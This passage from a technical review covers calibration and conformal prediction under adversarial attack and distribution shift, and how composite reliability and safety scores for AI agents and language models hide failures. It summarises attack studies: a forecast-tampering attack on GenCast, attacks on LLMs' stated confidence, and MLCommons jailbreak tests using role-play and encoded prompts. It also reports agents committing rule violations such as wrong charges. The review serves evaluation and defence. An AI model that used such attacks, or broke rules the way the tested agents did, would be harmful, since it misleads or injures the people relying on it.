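They then tried to improve these results by training the models further on images altered to damage calibration instead of accuracy. The best results on CIFAR-10 were:

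| Training | Worst-case ECE at distance 0.5 | Worst-case ECE at distance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original adversarial training | 49.30% | 56.36% |
| More adversarial training | 42.72% | 51.71% |
| Training against attacks on calibration | 41.32% | 47.08% |

More of the usual adversarial training could produce most of the improvement at a distance of 0.5 and about half of it at a distance of 1. The new method itself contributed more at 1. On ImageNet, it improved the result by only 1 to 2 points.

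Across all these CIFAR-10 models, higher certified accuracy tended to go with a lower worst-case ECE for small attacks but a higher one for larger attacks. Emde and colleagues suggest that a wide margin between the most probable label and the runner-up makes a label easier to certify but can also make the model overconfident. They leave the cause to later work.

### When a language model states its confidence

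Language models can state their confidence along with an answer, as in "B, 80%". *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tests attacks on this stated confidence using three sets of questions, including medical ones. Some attacks made small changes to the prompt, such as typos or synonyms. Others added words chosen to lower the model's confidence.

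Typos in one set of questions lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence by about 30 percentage points, the largest drop. Added words lowered the average confidence of a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, by almost as much in one test. For two stronger models, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, small changes to the questions lowered average confidence by about 4 to 7 points. All the models in the study were available by mid-2024, so the figures may not describe newer ones.

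Unlike the attacks on image classifiers, these attacks did not require the answer to stay the same, and it often changed. Averaged over the tests on Llama-3-8B, adding random words changed 45% of the answers that had been correct but left average confidence almost unchanged. Adding words chosen by the attack changed 56% of those answers and lowered average confidence by about 10 points. Much of the change in answers therefore came from adding any words at all, whereas the drop in confidence came from the choice of words.

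Lower confidence after an attack doesn't necessarily mean worse calibration. If the model was overconfident before the attack, or if the attack made more of its answers wrong, the lower confidence might be closer to its actual accuracy. Obadinma and Zhu mainly report changes in confidence and in answers, which aren't enough to calculate calibration error.

Attacks that aren't designed to change a model's confidence may mislead users more than attacks that are. Obadinma and Zhu also tested models on sentences that other researchers had altered to make models misjudge whether a text is positive or negative. Accuracy fell, but stated confidence fell by at most 5%. If a model's accuracy drops from 90% to 60% while its stated confidence drops only from 90% to 86%, a user who sees only the confidence will hardly notice the attack.

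### False storms from altered observations

Weather forecasting illustrates the difference between uncertainty estimates and resistance to tampering. Google's GenCast, an AI model, starts from measurements of the atmosphere and produces many possible forecasts, each with different random noise. The spread of these forecasts indicates how uncertain the weather is. If 40 of 50 forecasts show heavy rain over a city, a forecaster could read that as an 80% chance.

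Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, showed that an attacker could make GenCast predict hurricanes, heat waves and heavy rain that were not coming. The attack altered less than 0.1% of the measurements, which is less than a single polar-orbiting satellite supplies. It could also hide real danger, and in one test it changed the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina so that the storm appeared to miss New Orleans.

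The threat model assumes an attacker who knows the forecasting model completely, which is realistic because developers generally publish such models. The attacker's changes to the measurements must average out to zero for each type of measurement and stay within its normal variation. Imgrund and colleagues found that detection rates stayed below 3.1% even under ideal conditions for the defender.

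GenCast's range of forecasts doesn't protect against an attack if the altered measurements push most of the forecasts in the same direction. All the forecasts start from the same measurements, so their spread reflects the uncertainty GenCast learned in training, not the possibility that someone altered the measurements.

A good calibration record wouldn't reveal such an attack either. Suppose a weather service has issued 10,000 hurricane probabilities and an attacker changes one of them from 2% to 98%. This changes the ECE by at most 0.0002, even if the false warning makes a city evacuate. Imgrund and colleagues note that no certifiably robust weather models are available yet, and argue that agencies should delay large-scale use of AI forecasting unless they can fully trust the sources of their data.

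## What happens to coverage when inputs are attacked or the data change?

An attack on the input can make prediction sets miss the true label far more often than the nominal level allows. Suppose the hospital has set its conformal threshold on unaltered held-out scans, and the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 30%. An attacker then alters the next patient's scan so that the probability of "malignant", the true label, falls from 80% to 5%. The prediction set now leaves out "malignant", though the lesion has not changed.

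The coverage guarantee requires exchangeability, which makes the true label's score on a new scan equally likely to take any rank among the held-out scores. An attacker searches for changes that make this score worse, so the score tends to rank among the worst. A larger held-out set of clean scans wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of a threshold that is too strict for attacked scans.

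In *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022) set the threshold on clean images for a 90% coverage target, then attacked only the test images. With the simple score (one minus the model's probability for the true label), average coverage fell to 27% on CIFAR-10, 29% on CIFAR-100 and 38% on ImageNet.

The attacks made only tiny changes to the images. With the ℓ2 budget of 0.125 used for the two CIFAR data sets, an attacker who spread the change evenly over all 3,072 numbers in an image would shift each one by just over half a brightness level. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy under attack was also about 27%, so the prediction sets contained hardly any true labels that the network's top answer had missed.

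### Raising the threshold

Gendler and colleagues' remedy is to raise the threshold by the most that an attack could worsen the score. For an ordinary network nobody knows that amount, so they use randomized smoothing to limit it. They add random noise to many copies of the image, average a label's score over the copies, and convert the average with the inverse bell-curve function Φ⁻¹:

smoothed score = Φ⁻¹(average score over noisy copies)

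If the noise has standard deviation σ, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of δ can raise this smoothed score by at most δ/σ. The method therefore adds δ/σ to the threshold. Any true label included for the clean image under the original threshold is then also included for the attacked image, so coverage stays at 90% or more.

Suppose the original threshold corresponds to an average score of 0.7, so the set includes labels with an average probability of at least 30%. If δ is 0.125 and σ is 0.25, the smoothed threshold rises by 0.5, from 0.52 to 1.02. The new threshold corresponds to an average score of about 0.85, so the set includes labels with an average probability of at least 15%.

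In the experiments, this brought coverage under attack to slightly above 90%. Most of the recovery came from the smoothed score and a network trained on noisy images, which together gave coverage between 86.8% and 88.1% on the three data sets with the original threshold.

However, training on noisy images reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 89.9% to 75.2%. Without this training, the method still reached its target coverage, but its sets contained nine of the ten labels on average. The raised threshold also makes the sets larger than necessary when there is no attack. Gendler and colleagues suggest using a detector of altered images to decide when to raise the threshold, but the guarantee would then depend on the detector.

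### When coverage holds but the sets grow

An attack doesn't always reduce coverage. If the hospital alters its held-out scans the same way an attacker will alter the new ones, the two groups are exchangeable again and the coverage guarantee holds. But the model now gives the true labels on the held-out scans very low probabilities. If the threshold has to drop to 2% to include enough of those labels, the set for a new scan may contain all three diagnoses.

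In *The Pitfalls and Promise of Conformal Inference Under Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) tested networks without adversarial training. On clean images, the average prediction set contained 1.03 labels for CIFAR-10 and 2.39 for CIFAR-100. Under attack, coverage remained good, but the sets grew to include nearly all 10 labels for CIFAR-10 and nearly all 100 for CIFAR-100. They tested two scores under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and Gendler and colleagues' smoothed method under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, four times the budget in its original CIFAR tests.

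Coverage held because Liu and colleagues attacked both the held-out images and the test images with the same method. They acknowledge that this assumes the defender knows the attack. Their result is compatible with the fall in coverage to 27% in the earlier study, because the held-out images in that study were clean.

The two failures would look different to a doctor. A small set that omits the true diagnosis looks just like one that includes it, so the error may go unnoticed until follow-up. A set containing every diagnosis is useless, but it at least shows that the model can't narrow down the answer.

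An attacker might want to make prediction sets too large to be useful, for instance so that every scan goes to a human reader. Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025) designed such an attack in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*. It looks for a small change to the input that makes as many labels as possible score at least as high as the true one. The attacker doesn't need to know the target coverage or the threshold. On three image data sets, the attack produced larger prediction sets than existing attacks.

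Other attempts to target set size have had less effect. Liu and colleagues tried an attack that spreads a network's probabilities as evenly as possible over the labels. On CIFAR-100, an adversarially trained network's prediction sets contained 23.8 labels on average under this attack, the same as under PGD, an ordinary gradient-based attack.

### More robust accuracy, larger sets

Adversarial training makes the sets much smaller under attack, but the method with the highest adversarial accuracy doesn't necessarily give the smallest sets. Liu and colleagues compared plain adversarial training with two variants. TRADES adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's probabilities, and MART changes how much weight each training image gets. The table shows adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack, followed by the average number of labels in a set with a 90% target:

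| Data set | Labels | Plain adversarial training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 47.8%, 2.54 | 50.5%, 2.49 | 48.7%, 3.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 24.9%, 14.29 | 26.3%, 12.22 | 27.4%, 15.26 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 257 | 43.4%, 23.73 | 43.7%, 22.82 | 44.6%, 28.89 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 200 | 23.3%, 17.75 | 22.3%, 22.29 | 24.0%, 25.01 |

MART had higher adversarial accuracy and larger prediction sets than plain adversarial training on all four data sets. TRADES had larger prediction sets only on the bird photographs, where its adversarial accuracy was also lower. MART's sets may be larger partly because its coverage was slightly higher, such as 94.6% against 93.3% on CIFAR-10. On the bird photographs, however, its sets were about 40% larger although coverage differed by only 0.4 percentage points.

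Adversarial accuracy depends only on whether a model ranks the true label first, but the size of its prediction sets also depends on how far down the true label falls when the model is wrong. Suppose models A and B each label half of the attacked images correctly. If A ranks the true label second on the remaining images and B ranks it seventh, B will need much larger sets to reach 90% coverage.

The choice of attack can change the comparison. Under PGD, TRADES had larger prediction sets than plain adversarial training on all four data sets, although its adversarial accuracy was higher on three of them. AutoAttack led to smaller sets than PGD, even though it caused more misclassifications. For plain adversarial training on CIFAR-100, the average set had 14.3 labels under AutoAttack and 23.8 under PGD. This is likely because AutoAttack stops changing an image once the model misclassifies it,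 while PGD keeps lowering the true label's probability.

Set size also rises steeply with the attack budget. On Caltech-256, plain adversarial training produced sets averaging 22 labels under PGD at 4/255, 43 at 8/255, 79 at 12/255 and 137 at 16/255. Coverage stayed between 89.7% and 92.7%, so reporting only coverage would hide most of the attack's effect.

Liu and colleagues then changed the training to reduce set size. One version gives more weight to images whose true label ranks near the top but not first, reasoning that these images affect set size most. On CIFAR-100, this reduced the average set size under AutoAttack from 14.3 labels to 11.6. Accuracy under PGD attacks fell from 28.5% to 28.0%.

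### Guessing the strength of the attack

A hospital that attacks its held-out scans to set a threshold has to choose the attack's strength without knowing what strength a real attacker will use. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) predicts from theory that a stronger attack on the held-out data raises coverage, because it loosens the threshold, and that a stronger attack on the test data lowers it. Coverage should therefore stay close to the target over a range of test attack strengths around the one used to set the threshold.

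Coverage between 88% and 92% counted as acceptable for a 90% target. For a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 with attacks of 4/255, a threshold set at an attack strength of 8/255 kept coverage in this band for test attacks from 6/255 to 11/255. A threshold set at 16/255 did so from 14/255 to 20/255, but the average prediction set grew from about 4.4 labels to 5.3.

The training strength mattered a great deal. With the threshold set at 8/255, the CIFAR-10 results were:

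| Training attack | Coverage at 2/255 | Coverage at 8/255 | Coverage at 14/255 | Average set size at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.0% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 7.97 |
| 4/255 | 93.6% | 90.7% | 86.1% | 4.38 |
| 8/255 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% | 2.71 |
| 12/255 | 70.7% | 90.0% | 92.0% | 1.11 |
| 16/255 | 67.1% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 1.46 |

Coverage for the network trained at 8/255 stayed within the band at every attack strength tested, from 2/255 to 14/255. But for the two networks trained on the strongest attacks, coverage was worst under the weakest attack, the opposite of what the theory predicts. A hospital that used one of these networks and prepared for an attack of 8/255 could miss nearly a third of true labels if the actual attack were much weaker.

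Qian and Xing didn't test clean images; their weakest attack was 2/255. The trend in their results suggests that coverage on clean images would be above 90%, with sets larger than necessary, for networks with little or no adversarial training, but well below 90% for networks with strong adversarial training. Anyone who sets a threshold on attacked data should therefore measure coverage on clean data too.

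The attack itself may explain the reversal. Qian and Xing used a single-step gradient attack for both training and testing. A network trained heavily on images attacked this way may learn to recognise the traces of that one step and then do worse on images that lack them. The average set of 1.11 labels also looks suspiciously small. With 90% coverage, it implies that the network probably labelled nearly 80% or more of the attacked images correctly, while the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench reaches 75% under AutoAttack at the same perturbation budget. A multi-step attack might reduce coverage well below the levels reported.

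The results on other data sets also don't fully match Qian and Xing's summary, in which they report smaller sets after adversarial training. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 labels, the average set under an 8/255 attack contained 160 labels without adversarial training, 137 after training at 4/255 and 178 after training at 8/255, all too many to narrow down the answer much.

### Guarantees against every small change

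A threshold set on attacked data protects only against attacks similar to the one used. Certified methods, such as Gendler and colleagues' smoothed scores, guarantee coverage under every change within a stated distance. The guarantee for smoothed scores assumed the exact average over all possible noise, but Gendler and colleagues' program estimated that average from 64 or 256 noisy copies. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) added a correction for the estimation error. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this correction often produced trivial prediction sets, which give the user no information.

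Later methods made better use of the noisy copies, but still needed many of them. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, need only one. They add random noise once to each held-out image and once to the new image, then run ordinary split conformal prediction with a higher target. Instead of limiting how much an attack can change each score, they limit how much it can reduce coverage. For an attack within an ℓ2 distance of r:

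coverage under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(coverage without attack) − r/σ)

If σ is 0.5 and r is 0.25, coverage of 90% without an attack could fall to 78% with one. To guarantee 90% under attack, the method has to aim for 96.3% on images that nobody has attacked. The table shows the target this formula requires at several distances, along with Zargarbashi and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10:

| Guaranteed ℓ2 distance | Target needed without attack | Measured coverage without attack | Average set size |
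|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 93.6% | 93.7% | 2.94 |
| 0.25 | 96.3% | 96.6% | 3.74 |
| 0.50 | 98.9% | 99.0% | 5.30 |
| 0.75 | 99.7% | 100% | 10.00 |

The prediction sets jump to all ten labels at 0.75 partly because the held-out set is small. With a target of 99.7%, the threshold can't exclude any labels unless there are about 370 held-out cases, and this experiment used only about 205. A hospital that wanted the guarantee at that distance could therefore get smaller prediction sets by holding out more scans.

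On ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels, the average set contained 14.0 labels at a distance of 0.06 and 18.2 at 0.12. Set sizes varied widely. At 0.06, 14% of the sets contained at most one label and 63% contained at most ten.

The sets are about as large as those the best earlier method produces with roughly 70 to 110 noisy copies per image. When Zargarbashi and colleagues used a large vision transformer on 5,000 ImageNet images, their method took under three minutes, while the earlier method took nearly six hours with 128 copies. The formula concerns coverage, not the score, so the procedure also works for regression, including intervals for a lesion's diameter.

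Earlier smoothing methods ensure that a true label covered on the clean image remains covered on the attacked one. Using a single copy, Zargarbashi and colleagues guarantee only average coverage over fresh random noise. If the noise is fixed, an attacker who knows it can break the guarantee. The sets also vary more from one draw of noise to the next, so the same scan could get "malignant" on one run and "benign or malignant" on another.

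The certified distances are also small compared with the usual attack budgets. Changing every number in a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, more than twice the largest distance in the table. Qian and Xing report that in preliminary trials on CIFAR-100, Gendler and colleagues' smoothed method failed to keep its target coverage under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255. The method's guarantee covers only changes within the chosen ℓ2 distance, so this result doesn't contradict it.

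### New scanners and new patients

Natural distribution shift also breaks exchangeability, but its effect on coverage can be large, small or even favourable. In the study of chronic kidney disease, coverage fell below 25% for patients from another hospital database.

A change in the mix of cases alone can reduce coverage. Suppose 80% of the hospital's held-out scans come from scanner A and 20% from scanner B. Intervals of plus or minus 3 mm contain 95% of the true diameters on A and 70% on B, so overall coverage is 90%. If the hospital later takes 70% of its scans on B, coverage falls to 77.5%, even though the model is as accurate on each scanner as before. If it instead retires scanner B, coverage rises to 95%.

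Calibration can fail in the same way. Among the scans to which the model gave 80% confidence, it was right 95% of the time for one scanner and 65% for the other. If three quarters of these scans, instead of half, come from the second scanner, the model is right only 72.5% of the time and is overconfident.

Calibration can also survive a shift that reduces coverage. Suppose a classifier's probabilities are exactly right for every scan, and its prediction set includes every label given a probability of at least 30%. In the earlier example, such a set covered 97% of an easy type of scan and 75% of a hard type. If two thirds of the scans are easy, coverage is about 90%. If the mix shifts so that two thirds are hard, coverage falls to 82%. The classifier remains perfectly calibrated because it gives the hard scans suitably low confidence.

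### Giving some held-out cases more weight

If the hospital knows how the mix of cases has changed, it can correct the threshold. Gendler and colleagues describe a weighted version of conformal prediction that Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. Each held-out case gets a weight equal to how much more common its kind of input is among new cases. In the scanner example, the weights are:

- **Scanner A:** 30% ÷ 80% = 0.375
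- **Scanner B:** 70% ÷ 20% = 3.5

Of 500 held-out scans, 400 come from A and 100 from B. The error is at most 3 mm on 380 scans from A and 70 from B, which together make up 90% of the scans but only 77.5% of the total weight. Suppose the error is at most 4.5 mm on 392 scans from A and 88 from B. These scans make up 91% of the weight, or just over 90% after the method counts the new scan's weight as a possible miss. Intervals of plus or minus 4.5 mm would therefore restore the coverage.

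Reweighting works only under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome stays the same. It would fail if a software update on scanner B made every lesion look 2 mm larger. The guarantee also requires the correct weights, which are easy to calculate for two scanners but hard to estimate for detailed images. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the held-out set has no scans from it to reweight.

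The same weights can help with calibration, under the same conditions as for coverage. When the hospital groups scans by confidence to estimate how often the model is right, it can count each scan from B more heavily than each scan from A.

A different correction applies under label shift, when the frequency of each diagnosis changes but the appearance of each kind of lesion doesn't. Suppose malignant lesions fall from 30% of cases to 10% because a new screening programme brings in healthier patients. Among scans given a 50% probability of malignancy by a model calibrated before the change, malignant lesions become a third as common and other lesions about 1.3 times as common, so the true rate of malignancy falls to about 21%.

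The hospital can correct the probabilities by multiplying each one by the ratio of that diagnosis's new frequency to its old one, then rescaling them to add up to 100%. Gendler and colleagues note that Podkopaev and Ramdas adapted weighted conformal prediction to this case in 2021, using weights that depend on the label. Both corrections require the hospital to know or estimate the new frequencies.

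Another approach doesn't require knowing how the data changed. Cauchois and colleagues raise the threshold enough to maintain coverage for any new distribution of scores within a chosen distance of the old one, but that distance is hard to choose. Gendler and colleagues tested this method on attacked CIFAR-10 images, estimating the distance from the available data. Coverage fell short of 90% for a network trained on clean images. It reached 90% for a network trained with enough noise, but without a guarantee.

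No choice of weights on clean scans defends against attacks either, because an attacker can create images that resemble nothing in the held-out set and can change how an image relates to its true label.

### Adjusting the intervals as results come in

If the hospital keeps learning the true diameters, it can correct its intervals without knowing what has changed. Gendler and colleagues describe a method that Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, which adjusts the threshold after each new labelled case. A simple rule of this kind for a 90% target would be:

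- If an interval misses the true diameter, extend later intervals by 0.9 mm at each end.
- If it contains the true diameter, shorten them by 0.1 mm at each end.

Over n scans, the total change in the threshold is:

0.9 × misses − 0.1 × (n − misses) = misses − 0.1n

So the number of misses equals a tenth of the number of scans plus the threshold's net change in millimetres. If the threshold is 10 mm higher after 1,000 scans, there were 110 misses and coverage was 89%. This is arithmetic, so it holds however the patients, scanners or model change. As long as the threshold stays within a fixed range, coverage approaches 90% as the number of scans grows.

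But the hospital has to learn the true diameter soon after each scan, and for all of the year's patients, not only those who have surgery. If the results arrive six months late, the intervals will be wrong for up to six months after a shift. The rule also doesn't guarantee coverage for any one patient or group. Coverage could be 80% one month and 100% the next, or 95% on one scanner and 70% on the other.

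*Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (Bastani, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for data that arrive in sequence, which reaches its target coverage even when the data are adversarial. The method needs no held-out set, and its coverage is correct among cases that receive the same threshold. This rules out some ways of meeting the target on average, such as reporting very wide intervals most of the time and very narrow ones otherwise.

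Even so, good long-run coverage, like a good calibration record, gives little protection against a rare attack. After a miss, the simple rule slightly widens the next patient's interval, but it can't correct the one the surgeon has already used.

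## What does a single reliability or safety score hide?

Suppose three suppliers each offer the hospital a scan model and report three scores between 0 and 1. The calibration score is 1 minus the expected calibration error (ECE), the robustness score is adversarial accuracy, and the coverage score is the share of nominal 90% intervals that contain the true diameter.

| Model | Calibration | Robustness | Coverage | Equal-weight average | Average with half the weight on robustness |
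|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

All three models have an average score of 0.65, but they would fail in different ways at the hospital. Model A labels a tenth of scans correctly under attack. Model B's confidence differs from its accuracy by 40 percentage points on average, and its intervals miss about a third of the diameters. Model C's intervals miss nine diameters out of ten.

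Each model can rank first, depending on the rule used to choose. If robustness gets half the weight, model A falls from a tie with the others to last place, and model C ranks first. If the rule requires at least 0.5 on every score, only model B qualifies. If the hospital gives robustness no weight because no outsider can access its image files, model A ranks first with 0.925, against 0.625 for B and 0.525 for C.

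### What averaging assumes

An equal-weight average assumes that a gain of 0.1 on one property makes up for a loss of 0.1 on another. Model C's resistance to attack therefore offsets, in the average, intervals that are nearly always wrong. A hospital that never uses the intervals might accept that, but resistance to attack doesn't help a surgeon who plans operations with them.

The choice of scale also acts as a hidden weight. Corso and colleagues assigned 0 to an ECE of 0.5 in their equal-weight reliability score, which rose with temperature scaling even though robustness didn't improve. On that scale, model B's ECE of 0.40 scores 0.20 instead of 0.60, and its average falls to 0.52. Models A and C drop only to 0.63, so the three-way tie is broken even though the models and the weights haven't changed.

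Averaging also rewards coverage above the target, which isn't an improvement in itself. If model A reported an interval of 0 to 500 mm for every lesion, its coverage would rise to 1.00 and its average to 0.68, putting it first in the table even though no surgeon could use its intervals. Penalising any distance from 90% instead would treat 85% and 95% coverage as equally bad, but most surgeons would rather have an interval that is slightly too wide than one slightly too narrow.

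Minimum scores prevent one property from making up for another, but a minimum of 0.5 is stricter on some scales than on others. An adversarial accuracy of 50% would beat the best CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench, while 50% coverage is far too low for a 90% interval. Model B meets all three minimums even though its ECE is 0.40 and its intervals fall short of their stated coverage. If the hospital set separate limits, such as an ECE of at most 0.10, adversarial accuracy of at least 50% and coverage of at least 88%, it would reject all three models.

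### Twelve measurements of AI agents

The agent study by Rabanser and colleagues shows how such choices affect a real score. The 15 models' research tasks came from a benchmark called GAIA and their customer-service tasks from another called τ-bench. Twelve metrics cover four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the metrics measure | Part in the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions and similar costs | One third |
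| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score | One third, from the Brier score alone |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail, data formats change or users reword instructions | One third |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | None |

Each task's outcome consistency score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three succeed. An earlier formula gave zero to any task whose five runs did not all have the same result. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that this formula overestimated the variance of pass-or-fail results, and that outside readers spotted the mistake.

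An agent that usually fails can still get a fairly high reliability score. Under the consistency formula, an agent that keeps failing the same tasks counts as consistent. Each robustness metric is accuracy under changed conditions divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1, and an agent that was already failing has little accuracy to lose. The lowest-ranked agent on the Princeton tracker completed only 16.7% of its tasks but has an overall reliability of 0.69, while the highest-ranked completed 74.6% and has 0.87.

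Rabanser and colleagues want to measure reliability separately from accuracy, because an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably. Overall reliability still tends to rise with accuracy, and the six most accurate agents are also the six most reliable. But a buyer who sees only the reliability score could assume that an agent scoring 0.69 is moderately capable.

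Weighting predictability, consistency and robustness equally doesn't give them equal influence on the ranking. Among the 15 agents, predictability ranges from 0.43 to 0.84, while consistency and robustness each vary by only 0.15. Predictability therefore accounts for most of the difference between the best and worst agents. Robustness is already above 0.9 for 12 of the 15, so improving it can add little to future scores.

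This affects how to read the study's main conclusion, that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy climbed. The trend in the overall score depends on which measures are averaged, and an average that includes one close to its maximum would rise slowly even if the others improved quickly. The conclusion also has some support apart from the average, since agents' outcomes still varied between identical runs.

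### Better calibration, same blind spots

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were better calibrated, but that discrimination generally improved on τ-bench and not on GAIA.

The overall score can hide weak discrimination. On the Princeton tracker, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 have overall reliability scores of 0.85 and 0.84, averaged over the two benchmarks, but discrimination scores of 0.54 and 0.74. A company that wanted to send an agent's doubtful work to a person would have good reason to prefer GPT-5.5, although τ-bench's 26 tasks make such comparisons noisy.

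The Brier score is supposed to reflect both calibration and discrimination, yet the predictability scores based on it are almost the same, 0.81 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.82 for GPT-5.5. This is partly because Gemini completed more of the tasks (80.0%, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.5), and a Brier score is easier to keep low when nearly all outcomes are the same. An agent that succeeded on 80% of tasks and always stated 80% confidence would have a discrimination of 0.5 but a predictability score of 0.84, higher than either model's.

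Errors in the benchmark can also make an agent look unreliable. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves a task with high confidence looks overconfident. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. On Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an overall reliability of 0.74 on the original tasks and 0.81 on the verified ones. Its predictability rises from 0.56 to 0.78, while its robustness falls slightly, from 0.96 to 0.93.

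### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because the worst harm comes from rare events. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. If safety were a quarter of the overall score, a drop in safety from 1.00 to 0.99 would lower the total by only 0.0025, which a tiny improvement in prompt robustness could cancel out. They recommend treating any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard limit.

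The separate safety score has a similar weakness, though:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

The safety score is 1 minus the frequency of violations multiplied by their severity, which is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a serious one. An agent that commits a serious violation in 1% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks. Even deleting a database can't be weighted above 1. The study also reports frequency and severity separately, which is more informative. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

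"Safety" here covers rules the agent breaks while doing legitimate work, as judged by another language model, GPT-4o. "Robustness" covers only natural variation and accidental faults. The study doesn't measure interval coverage. In its "accuracy-coverage curves", coverage means the share of tasks the agent attempts when it can decline those it is least confident about. A high overall reliability score is therefore no evidence that an agent resists attack or that its intervals contain the true value at their stated rate.

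### The case for one number

People who choose between models need to rank them, and a long list of metrics doesn't produce a ranking by itself. If the hospital can buy only one product, it has to decide how much coverage it would give up for more robustness, whether or not it writes the weights down. A published formula at least lets others see and question that decision.

Combining measures can also prevent a model from scoring well with unhelpful outputs. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index for language models, based on five sets of tests. If the index counted only refusals of harmful requests, a model that refused every request would get the highest score. The index therefore averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate of answering harmless ones, giving refusals more weight. Calibration and coverage also need to be combined with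 other measures, because a model that always reports the same confidence can have an ECE of zero, and one that gives enormous intervals can have 100% coverage.

Proper scoring rules give the strongest theoretical support for using a single number. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true belief. The Brier score, which is the squared error of a stated probability, is proper. If an agent has a 70% chance of success and states a probability p, its expected squared error is (p − 0.7)² + 0.21, which is lowest when p is 0.7. A similar rule for 90% intervals adds the interval's width to 20 times the distance of any miss, and lower scores are better. An interval of 14 to 20 mm for a lesion's diameter scores 6 if it contains the true value and 16 if the true value is 20.5 mm. The rule penalises both width and misses, and unlike coverage, it accounts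 for the size of a miss.

But the Brier score evaluates only a probability, and the interval rule evaluates only a range in millimetres. Neither determines how to weigh these two kinds of error against each other or against the mislabelling of a tampered scan. To weigh them, the hospital would have to know how much harm each kind of error does and how often attacks will occur. It could then calculate the expected harm from each model, which would be a sensible single number for that hospital. Another hospital, where errors do different amounts of harm or attacks are more or less frequent, could rank the same models in the opposite order. Both would need the separate figures first, and Rabanser and colleagues likewise advise users to look at the metrics that matter for their own application instead of relying on the equal-weight average.

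A single score loses more information when the measures it combines don't rise and fall together. Corso and colleagues found little sign that calibration and adversarial robustness do so in image classifiers. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. A single safety score would mix at least these three. Many of the benchmarks also overlap, so adding up their results can count the same trait several times.

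### A safety grade before and after an attack

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, grades language models by their violation rate, which is how often they give unacceptable answers to hazardous prompts. *AILuminate* (2025) describes five grades, the highest of which, "Excellent", requires a violation rate below 0.1%. The other four depend on the system's violation rate divided by that of a reference system: 0.5 or less is "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 is "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 is "Fair", and 3 or more is "Poor".

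MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* gives the cut-offs as percentages, which imply a violation rate of about 15.4% for the reference system:

| Grade | Share of responses that violate the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | 0.1% to 7.7% |
| Good | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | 46.3% or more |

A system with a "Good" grade can give unacceptable answers to more than a fifth of the hazardous prompts. One "Good" system can have three times the violation rate of another. If MLCommons switched to a reference system with a lower violation rate, some grades would fall even if the graded systems stayed the same.

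The jailbreak benchmark grades each system twice, first on ordinary hazardous prompts and then under a standard set of attacks, such as role-playing and encoded requests. On average, the share of acceptable responses was 19.81 percentage points lower under attack. According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, the same automated evaluator grades both sets of responses, so a change of evaluator can't explain the drop.

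Of 39 systems, 35 got a lower grade under attack. Twenty-nine dropped by one grade, five went from "Good" to "Poor", and one went from "Very Good" to "Fair". Two other systems had also started with "Very Good", and they must have dropped to "Good", since no system did better than that under attack. The ordinary grade didn't distinguish these two from the one that fell further.

MLCommons reports that the attacks compromised every system to some extent, including the four whose grades didn't change. A system already graded "Poor" can't be graded any lower, and one near the top of a band can get much worse without leaving it.

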